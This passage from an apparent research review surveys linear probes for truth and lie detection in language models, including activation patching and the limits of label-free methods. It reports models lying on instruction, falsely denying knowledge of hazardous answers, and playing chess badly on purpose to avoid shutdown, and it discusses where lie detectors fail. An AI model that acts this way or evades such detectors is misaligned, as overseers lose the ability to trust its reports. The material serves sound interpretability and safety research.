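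This classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could have computed part of the distinction between true and false itself. Marks and Tegmark used linear probes on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They don't say that these were base models, but they too give the names without "chat". In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two sets have no obvious common feature except that their statements are true or false.

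The results varied with model size. In the smallest model, activations for number comparisons differed mainly by surface features of the statement, such as whether it contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the largest model, the direction was the same for both.

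Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were just detecting likely text. For plain statements about cities, truth and probability go together, but negation reverses the relationship. LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. They also trained probes on 10,000 unrelated texts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance at separating true from false statements on the datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The truth probes must have been using something besides the text's probability.

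### Turning a false statement into a true one

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model also uses this information by changing its activations and observing its output. To find where to intervene, they first gave the model a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, and asked for the label TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacements at the end of the statement, including its full stop, moved the answer towards TRUE, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there.

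Next, they added the truth direction to the activations of false statements at these positions, and subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured how this changed the model's probability for TRUE minus its probability for FALSE. For example, this difference might average −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to +0.48, it has covered 1.28 of the 1.6 between the two averages, an effect of 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the model favours TRUE as strongly for the altered false statements as it does for true ones.

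The table shows the effects on statements about Spanish words. The first three directions come from statements about cities and their negations, and the last comes from the likely and unlikely texts.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
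| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference in means, likely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first three probes classified these statements about equally well, yet in the 13-billion-parameter model the difference in means had a much larger effect than the other two, as expected from the two-dimensional example. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction the model's output depends on.

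The last row complicates a simple reading of the results, because a direction that has nothing to do with facts also changed many labels. This is perhaps because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always the more probable ones, but Marks and Tegmark list the result as unexplained. The prompt also asked the model to label statements as true or false, so the experiment shows that the model uses the information in these directions when judging a statement. It might not use it when writing freely.

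### Negation and the second direction

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned something that merely went along with truth in its training data. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a more precise explanation, that truth affects activations along two directions and probes trained on affirmative statements mix them up. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

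a ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues fit both directions by least squares, which minimises the formula's squared errors.

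Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). The formula then gives these activations:

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

Subtracting the false average from the true average for the affirmative statements alone gives (2, 4). The true negated statement scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 on this direction, and the false one scores +6, so the probe gets both wrong. Including the negated statements in the averages cancels out the second number and gives (2, 0), which classifies all four statements correctly.

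Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B. They trained on both affirmative and negated statements and reached about 94% accuracy on topics left out of the training. Ordinary logistic regression did just as well when trained on the same mixture, so the variety of statements mattered more than the new method. Accuracy fell to 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or". They repeated the analysis on the LLaMA3-8B base model and found the same two-dimensional structure, again with the clearest separation at layer 12. *Social Priors* (2026) later applied the method to Qwen3-32B, which is probably not a base model, and perfectly separated true from false statements about cities and Spanish words, both affirmative and negated.

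In the example, the affirmative probe fails on negated statements because t_P is longer than t_G. If the two were the same length, the probe would do no better than chance on those statements, and if t_P were shorter, it would classify them correctly. Real models seem to go through all three cases in order from early to late layers. Marks and Tegmark saw this in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite at first, then orthogonal, and finally aligned.

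Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the variation related to truth each direction accounted for across the layers of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for the larger share. In the early layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards, with false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

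They also found that truth became readable later, and less reliably, when checking a statement required arithmetic or counting, for example how many cities in a list are in Germany. All their models were instruction-tuned, but base models are unlikely to do better on such statements.

Together, the results on GPT-J, OPT, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA 3 indicate that pretraining alone can produce a signal that separates true from false in simple factual statements, and that a linear probe can read it. It is unclear whether the signal tracks truth or something close to it. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their probes could be detecting what people commonly believe.

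### Why predicting text would produce such a signal

The sentences in a base model's training text aren't labelled true or false, but Azaria and Mitchell suggested that representing whether a sentence is true helps the model predict what comes next. For example, a writer is fairly likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by explaining that people used to believe this, while text that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

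They also explain why a model that carries such a signal may still write falsehoods. The model can't take back a token once it has written it, so by the time its activations mark a statement as false, it has already written the statement. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible start to a sentence, because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 finished it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is one of the largest.

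Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turned the first idea into a model small enough to analyse. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. Their evidence comes from news articles in which annotators labelled each event as having happened or not. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false by these labels, so two events in the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time by chance. The actual figure was roughly double that, at 0.09%. But a correct report that an attack did not happen also counts as a false event under this kind of labelling, so the figures are only indirect evidence that false claims cluster.

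In the toy world, each training example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are right. Otherwise, the program picks both at random. Someone who sees a wrong first attribute therefore knows that the second will be random too. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate how much this knowledge reduces the average loss on the second attribute when there are many possible attributes:

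−ρ · log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) · log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit if half the examples are true. If 99% are true, it is about 0.08 bits, which still gives a weak incentive.

They trained a transformer with a single layer on such data, with 99% true examples and 512 subjects. The model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the right attribute for every subject, and it predicted that attribute with near certainty even when the example began with a wrong one. A linear probe could not yet separate true examples from false ones. The probe began to work rather suddenly at about 7,500 batches, after roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer when the example began with a wrong attribute. This order makes sense, because the model can't identify Rome as the wrong capital of France until it has learned the right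 one.

The model detects the mismatch by comparing what it has memorised with the text. When it processes "capital of France", it adds a component for the expected answer, Paris, and when it processes the actual answer, it subtracts a component for that. The two components largely cancel if the answers match; otherwise both remain and the activation is longer. Similarly, the model subtracts a component for the subject in the text and adds one for the subject that belongs with the answer.

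*Layer normalisation*, a standard step in transformers that rescales activations to a fixed length, turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. Suppose the rest of the activation has a squared length of 2, including a component of length 1 that favours the right second answer. After a true statement, the other terms cancel, and rescaling to a length of 1 leaves that component at 1/√2, or 0.71. After a false statement, the mismatch adds 4 to the squared length, so rescaling leaves the component at 1/√6, or 0.41. The smaller component produces smaller scores and so a less confident prediction, which is appropriate when the next attribute will be random.

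Rescaling also lets a linear probe detect the difference. Before rescaling, mismatches can point in any direction, so no flat boundary separates them from the matches. Afterwards, any component present in every example is larger after true statements than after false ones, so a threshold on that component can separate the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear separator exists in their simplified model only with this normalisation step, and probes on the trained model also worked only after it.

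The signal emerged even when only one example in a thousand was false, though it took longer. It did not emerge in the fully trained models when every example was true.

Ravfogel and colleagues then ran two checks in settings closer to real language models. In the first, they trained small transformers with two to nine layers on English sentences about people's languages, birthplaces and similar facts, in pairs that were either both true or both false. The same two phases appeared, and by the end of training, a statement's truth could be read almost perfectly from the last layer. So the effect doesn't depend on an artificial vocabulary, but they had built the clustering of true and false statements into the data.

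The other check used Llama-3-8B, apparently the base version, whose training data the researchers did not control. When the model completed a sentence about which language someone speaks, it gave the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences of the same type than after true ones. A linear probe separated true from false sentences of this type with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding three times the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

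These results fit the theory, though a general tendency to continue whatever pattern the prompt sets could also explain the first. Ravfogel and colleagues present their circuit as one possible route and don't claim that large models use it. In the toy world, the true answer is the one that most often follows the subject, so if "seven years of bad luck" followed broken mirrors more often than "the glass breaks" in the training text, this mechanism would mark the superstition as true.

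### Learning who tells the truth

A model could avoid that mistake by learning something about the people who write the text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models do this. Encyclopedias, scientific bodies and careful newspapers have similar styles and agree on many facts. A model that groups them into what Joshi and colleagues call a truthful *persona* can predict that such a source will also be right about a subject the model has never seen it cover. The model could then use the persona to favour a true answer over a more common false one.

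Their tests on a full-sized language model used Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, so they don't directly concern base models. In one test, before Alpaca had written anything, a linear probe used its activations on TruthfulQA questions to predict whether its answer would be true. The probe did better than chance but not very well, scoring about 65% on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Since no answer existed yet, the probe must have picked up something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption that invites an answer based on folklore.

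In the other test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers true before fine-tuning and 74% after. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia or search questions didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

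However, a shortcut might explain some of this result. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that a model can generalise from false answers than from true ones.

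To test where such a persona would come from, they trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic written by imaginary speakers. Each operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one version of the data, some speakers were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. In another, each speaker was right about some operations and wrong about others, so no group of speakers was reliable across operations.

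The researchers then tested the model on a speaker who had been right about three operations and had never used the fourth in the training data. The model favoured the true answer in the first version but the false one in the second, because the most similar speaker in the second version's training data had been wrong about that operation. Both datasets contained the true answers, but only the first had a pattern that connected them.

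This account and Ravfogel and colleagues' account are compatible, and may explain different parts of the evidence. Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities all follow one template, so the true and false ones don't differ in style, and the model has to compare each statement with what it has memorised. Style and speaker are more likely to matter for questions like the one about the mirror, where the training text contains two well-known answers from different kinds of people.

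Joshi and colleagues also tested whether their arithmetic model computed only the answer that the current speaker would give. Just before the model answered, linear probes could read the true answer from its activations with 92% to 100% accuracy, depending on the speaker, and the false answer with 79% to 96%. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that matched the speaker. If a large base model does the same with the broken mirror, fine-tuning would only have to change which answer it outputs. So far, the evidence for this comes from a four-layer model trained on data that labelled every speaker by name.

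## What the probes measure: truth, belief, plausibility or lying

A probe that separates true statements about cities from false ones could be detecting any of four properties: whether the statement is true, whether the model takes it to be true, whether people are likely to write or believe it, or whether the speaker is lying, which means saying something while taking it to be false. Simple facts can't show which property the probe detects, because the four nearly always go together. "Paris is in France" is true, models have learned it, many people have written it, and anyone who says it is probably sincere. Researchers need statements on which the properties differ, and the table gives one for each pair.

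| Properties | Statement | How they come apart |
|---|---|---|
| True / taken to be true | "Facebook's parent company is called Facebook." | It has been false since 2021, but a model trained only on older text takes it to be true. |
| True / likely | "The city of Paris is not in Japan." | It is true, but LLaMA-2-70B favours "France" as the last word. |
| True / a lie | "Facebook's parent company has a different name," from the older model after an instruction to lie | It is true, but the model takes it to be false. |
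| Taken to be true / likely | "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck." | People often write it, but a model may take it to be false. |
| Taken to be true / a lie | "Chicago is in Canada," in a user's question about whether this is so | The model takes it to be false, but nobody is lying. |
| Likely / a lie | "The Earth is flat," from a model after an instruction to lie | It is a lie and also the most likely reply. |

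A probe's only input is the model's activations, so it can detect truth only as far as the model has information about it. It is harder to define what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's *default belief* as the answer it gives consistently across five random samples when acting as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. This definition works for an assistant, but a base model may give one answer when continuing an encyclopedia article and another when continuing a page from a conspiracy website.

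### Negation and the problem of belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30B, a base model. On scientific statements, a topic they had left out of the training data, it was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

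Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that the classifier might have learned instead of truth, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". Better datasets can rule out some of these, but ruling out all of them is hard because researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know, and those tend to be statements that appear in textbooks and that most people believe.

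Bürger and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues later found that probes handle negated statements well if they train on both affirmative and negated statements or read a middle layer instead of an early one. This largely answers the objection about negation. The choice of layer can't fully explain the reversal, since Levinstein and Herrmann still saw it when they read the last eight or so of LLaMA's 60 layers. Their classifier was a small neural network, which may have fitted the peculiarities of affirmative sentences more closely than a linear probe would.

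The objection about belief is harder to answer. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who makes excellent stock predictions by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions don't report what the uncle thinks. A probe is similar, because it is trained to match the labels, whatever the model does with the same information. Drawing on work by Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann propose that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. A probe's high accuracy shows only that the first condition is met.

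They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, and they don't conclude that the models have none. Like Azaria and Mitchell, they think that keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text.

### Methods without labels find what stands out

Levinstein and Herrmann applied contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, to LLaMA 30B and got accuracies between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because accuracy is computed using the better of the two labellings. In two of the three layers they tried, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04. The probe was detecting the word "not", although the method includes a step meant to hide whether a sentence is negated.

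Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the method's formula can't prefer truth to other properties. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let the probe score the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0 when the number is even, and do the reverse when it is odd. For an even-lettered question, the two terms of the loss are then

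[1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and min(1, 0)² = 0

The same holds for questions with an odd number of letters, so the probe has a perfect loss without using the answers. The proof shows that nothing in the search itself favours truth, and that the outcome depends on which properties are easiest to find. It doesn't show that a linear probe could recover the number of letters from the activations.

Their experiments mainly used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model from Google DeepMind. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. The method did this well until the team added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly.

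A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the team added a line saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. In another test, Alice classified texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted her wrong answers on new texts about companies. Two other label-free methods mostly still gave the right topic.

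Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and superstitious people, and each set of beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. However, they acknowledge that the probe in the first Alice experiment may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one earlier in it, rather than represent Alice's opinion.

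Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained information about truth. The difficulty is finding the right direction without labels. The experiments included TruthfulQA, where common beliefs are often false, so the result is weak evidence that Chinchilla's activations distinguish truth from popularity. It is weak because a probe could score well by learning to favour "no".

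The label-free methods did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. Farquhar and colleagues count this against the methods, since a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. But the instruction may be relevant, because it indicates which kind of answer should follow, and similar wording changed what GPT-3 wrote.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy by holding the wording fixed. It studies cases in which instruction-tuned models claim not to know the answer to a hazardous question although other tests show that they do. Of 139 such lies from Llama 3.3 70B, 125 were plain denials of knowledge. A rule that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, would score a random lie above a random honest reply about 92% of the time. This measure, called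 AUROC, is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and below 0.5 when the ranking is reversed.

The team first tried directions that separate deceptive from honest role-play, and found that these mainly tracked the reply's wording. When lies and honest replies both consisted of "I do not know the answer", the three main directions did no better than random ones on two of the four models. The team then built a *knowledge direction* from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denials. They took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. The two sets of questions also differed in subject and form, which may explain part of this result. Where the direction works, it seems to track whether the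 model knows the answer, which is only one part of lying.

### Prompts, roles and conversations

If a probe detects a settled belief, its reading shouldn't change much with the prompt. Poulis and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", either alone or with a request to say whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the truth directions in the two cases were nearly at right angles in some layers. Directions from differently worded requests were much more alike. One possible reason is that, when a model is asked to judge a statement, the probe may partly detect the answer the model is about to produce.

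The request sometimes made probes more general. When it was included, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic separated true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96, but the probe transferred weakly otherwise. Other gaps remained even when the model had the relevant information. A probe trained on statements that count cities in a list of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. When a probe fails to transfer, the model may therefore still have the information but represent truth along a different direction for the new task.

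Role-play separates what a model ordinarily says from what a character says. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three instruction-tuned models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They tested whether probes rank the assistant's true replies above the characters' false ones. When each reply follows the prompt that produced it, a probe can succeed just by detecting which prompt was used, so the team also placed both replies after the same character prompt.

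They built three more tests in which another property favours the false answer. In one, earlier examples make the false answer more likely. In another, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. The last asks for an answer in square brackets and compares "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

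| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | False answer likelier | Character believes it | False answer follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts and negations | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
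| Chat replies plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, the probes still rank the true answer first when the false one is more likely, which is good evidence that truth probes don't only measure likelihood. The last column shows a different weakness in nearly all the earlier probes. They ranked a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that didn't, so they must have been sensitive to whether the model was following instructions.

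The last row shows the team's own probe. Its training data included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from both obedience and likelihood, so its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its success with the characters is more informative because no such characters appeared in its training data. Other confounding properties probably remain undiscovered. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three extra tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both replies followed the same character prompt.

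These results show that a carefully trained probe can recover the assistant's default belief while the model plays someone else. They can't show whether the probe detects that belief or the truth, because the team discarded every question the assistant got wrong.

Conversations raise the further problem that a model's answers can change. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether an instruction-tuned model's first answer to a trivia question was correct (Qwen2.5-7B in the main experiment), then left the probe unchanged as the conversation continued. The probe followed the answer that the model kept. Its estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.38 on average when the user merely asked again and the model kept a wrong answer. The estimate also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model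 out of a right answer.

After the user argued for wrong answers, the AUROC of such probes on questions outside their training data fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Asking the model whether its own answer was true still worked well, with an AUROC of 0.85 before and 0.86 after. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probability it gave to that answer being true hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation that repeating the answer had made the model more convinced of it and the probe had correctly detected this. Two plausible measures of the model's belief therefore gave different results for the same reply.

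The effect may not be general. On questions the probe hadn't been trained on, the effect remained clear in Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama 3 8B, but it didn't hold up in four other models. Tran doesn't claim that the probe measures a psychological state or that the signal causes the model to keep its answer.

### Telling a model to lie

A false answer can be a mistake, so a study of lying needs evidence that the model had the right answer. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, chose true-or-false statements that a small chat model already judged correctly with high confidence. They gave these statements to LLaMA-2-70b-chat, a much larger post-trained model, with instructions to be truthful or to lie. With the best prompts, it was correct more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% when told to lie. Without the right answers, it would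 have been correct about half the time, so it must have used them to produce the wrong ones. It was much harder to get the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to lie reliably.

Campbell and colleagues trained linear probes on the outputs of the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between token positions. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained under one instruction were about 90% accurate under the other. After about layer 23 of 80, accuracy could fall to 10%, and the truth directions for the two instructions were nearly opposite. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model, when lying, first computes whether the statement is true and then reverses the result.

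To test which layers matter, the researchers copied activations from an honest run into a lying run on the same statement. Replacing the activations in layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Replacing the outputs of only 46 attention heads in these layers, 0.9% of the model's total, raised the share to 83%. On other topics, replacing the outputs of the same heads gave only 40% to 72% accuracy. Copying activations from a lying run into an honest one made the model lie, and its accuracy on scientific facts fell from 96% to about 20%.

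These experiments locate a step that the model uses when it follows an instruction to lie, but they don't isolate a signal that means "this is a lie". A simpler explanation for the reversal in later layers is that the probe reads the word the model is about to write, which after a true statement is "True" if the model is honest and "False" if it is lying. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes can predict the coming word in two smaller instruction-tuned models under both honest and deceptive instructions, best in the middle to late layers. The heads that Campbell and colleagues copied could be carrying that word, or the instruction to reverse it.

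Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to separate truth from honesty more directly. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies, because the user now expects falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary factual statements did little better than chance at predicting these labels, and a probe trained on these labels mostly ranked ordinary false statements above true ones (AUROC about 0.28). Yet a single linear probe trained on all their datasets together did well in both settings. That probe can't be measuring literal truth, because it classifies true statements as honest in one setting and as lies in the other. It might be measuring whether a statement is what the situation calls for.

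### Detectors trained on many kinds of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn a general notion of lying from examples. They fine-tuned models to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" about a conversation, rather than using activation probes. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. For instance, a model might deny a client's criminal conviction while playing a public relations representative, or choose a bad chess move because a strong performance would lead to its shutdown.

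The team first asked each question neutrally to record what the model said without pressure, then looked for answers that contradicted this under pressure. GPT-5 reviewed the results and changed about a quarter of the labels. The team then trained Google's Gemma 3 models as detectors on half of the types of lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on these types, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking an untrained detector. Training on a greater variety of lies didn't close the gap. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike, such as denying an ability to draw with text characters and playing chess badly on purpose.

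The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. This is a strong result for lie detection, but not necessarily for introspection. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. A capable reader can also often spot a lie from the conversation, and in some settings the prompt told the model to lie.

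Hopkins and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure to generalise. A model may have no access to why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star beside a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then gave an explanation that never mentioned the star. It may have made up that explanation rather than concealed the real one. A model that changes its answer to agree with a user may be uncertain and responding to a cue. A model playing a representative may hold different beliefs within that role. In each case, the label "lie" may be wrong, and the detector learns surface features of the setting instead.

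The same doubt affects models that researchers have trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reviewed how the makers of seven families of such models had checked what the models believed, and warned that the models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can also reliably deceive people without saying anything false, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss this kind of deception.

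### Lying in base models

None of these studies has shown a lying feature, as distinct from a truth feature, in a base model. The evidence is limited because the experiments on instructed lies, role-play and false denials used post-trained models. Ying and colleagues came closest, by studying cases where a model answers a science question and then switches to an answer that a self-described expert prefers. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements separated these switches from cases where the model kept its answer, with an AUROC of 0.74. The truth feature therefore carries over moderately well to answers given to please someone, but it doesn't distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

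A base model may well have the information that a lying feature would need. Its activations can separate true statements from false ones, and Chinchilla's activations contained information about what Alice had said she thought. To represent a lie, the model would also have to compare what a speaker says with what that speaker believes. This would help it predict fiction and court reports, so it wouldn't be surprising if pretraining produced it.

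A fairly simple experiment could test this. In one story, a superstitious grandmother tells a child that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. In another, a cousin who thinks the superstition is nonsense says the same words to frighten the child. A truth probe should score the sentence the same in both stories, while a lying probe, trained on other stories that never use words like "lied", should score it differently.

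## What post-training does to the truth direction

Post-training could change a model's representation of truth in two ways. It could rotate the truth direction, so that true and false statements are still separated, but along a different line. It could also move particular statements across the boundary, such as moving "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" from the true side to the false side. For simple facts, the usual mixture of SFT and preference training seems to leave the direction nearly unchanged. Training meant to instil a false fact or a new character can move statements a long way.

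### Where a model keeps its facts

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B: the base model, a version post-trained with SFT only, and the developer's finished assistant, or *instruct model*. Other teams had made the SFT versions with the open Tülu collections of example responses, so these were not intermediate stages of the instruct models.

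To find out whether these versions store facts in the same places, the team used *activation patching*, the method of replacing one activation at a time that Marks and Tegmark had used on statements about Chicago and Toronto. Here the activations came from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and went into a false one that differed only in the subject, "The city of Seattle is in France". Each prompt included four labelled examples, so that even a base model would answer TRUE or FALSE, and the team measured

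log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

Suppose that for the Seattle statement, the model normally gives FALSE a probability of 0.9 and TRUE a probability of 0.1, which makes the measure −2.2. If replacing one activation changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the measure rises to 1.4, so that activation must carry information the model uses to tell the statements apart. Repeating this for every layer and token, and averaging over many pairs of statements, shows which activations carry this information.

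In all the versions, the important positions were the subject, the object (here the country) and the last token. The base Llama model's map correlated with those of the other two versions at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. One of these sets came from the SFT data, so the result also holds for facts included in later training. The Mistral correlations were nearly as high, except on one set where the SFT version called most false statements true and patching had little to detect.

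The maps agree on the main locations but differ in some details. Before comparing them, Du and colleagues divided the values into 20 steps and set the lower ten to zero, which hides small differences. Even after this step, single positions sometimes differed by half the scale.

Two models could also encode facts in the same places but in different ways. To check, Du and colleagues copied activations from one model into another. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained models, but activations from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. They conclude that the old representations still work after post-training and that new ones form beside them. This counts against the simplest version of the superficial view, that post-training changes only how a model answers.

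### The same direction before and after

Du and colleagues next computed each model's truth direction as the difference in means between true and false statements. The directions from the three versions of Llama had high cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. They then fitted a probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the accuracy for Llama.

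| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06% | 94.65% | 95.91% |
| Spanish words | 97.16% | 95.18% | 98.94% |
| Inventors | 92.72% | 88.73% | 92.18% |
| Classes of animals | 97.20% | 98.75% | 96.46% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02% | 96.18% | 95.13% |
| Scientific facts | 77.05% | 82.47% | 80.86% |

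On the instruct model, the base model's probe averaged 93.2% and the instruct model's own probe 92.7%. Results for the SFT version and for Mistral's instruct model were similar. Du and colleagues left Mistral's SFT version out of this test because it performed at chance.

The base probe also did better on the instruct model than on the base model for four of the six sets, by almost 15 points on cities. Post-training may have made true and false statements easier to separate along the probe's direction, or it may only have shifted all the activations to a better position relative to the probe's threshold.

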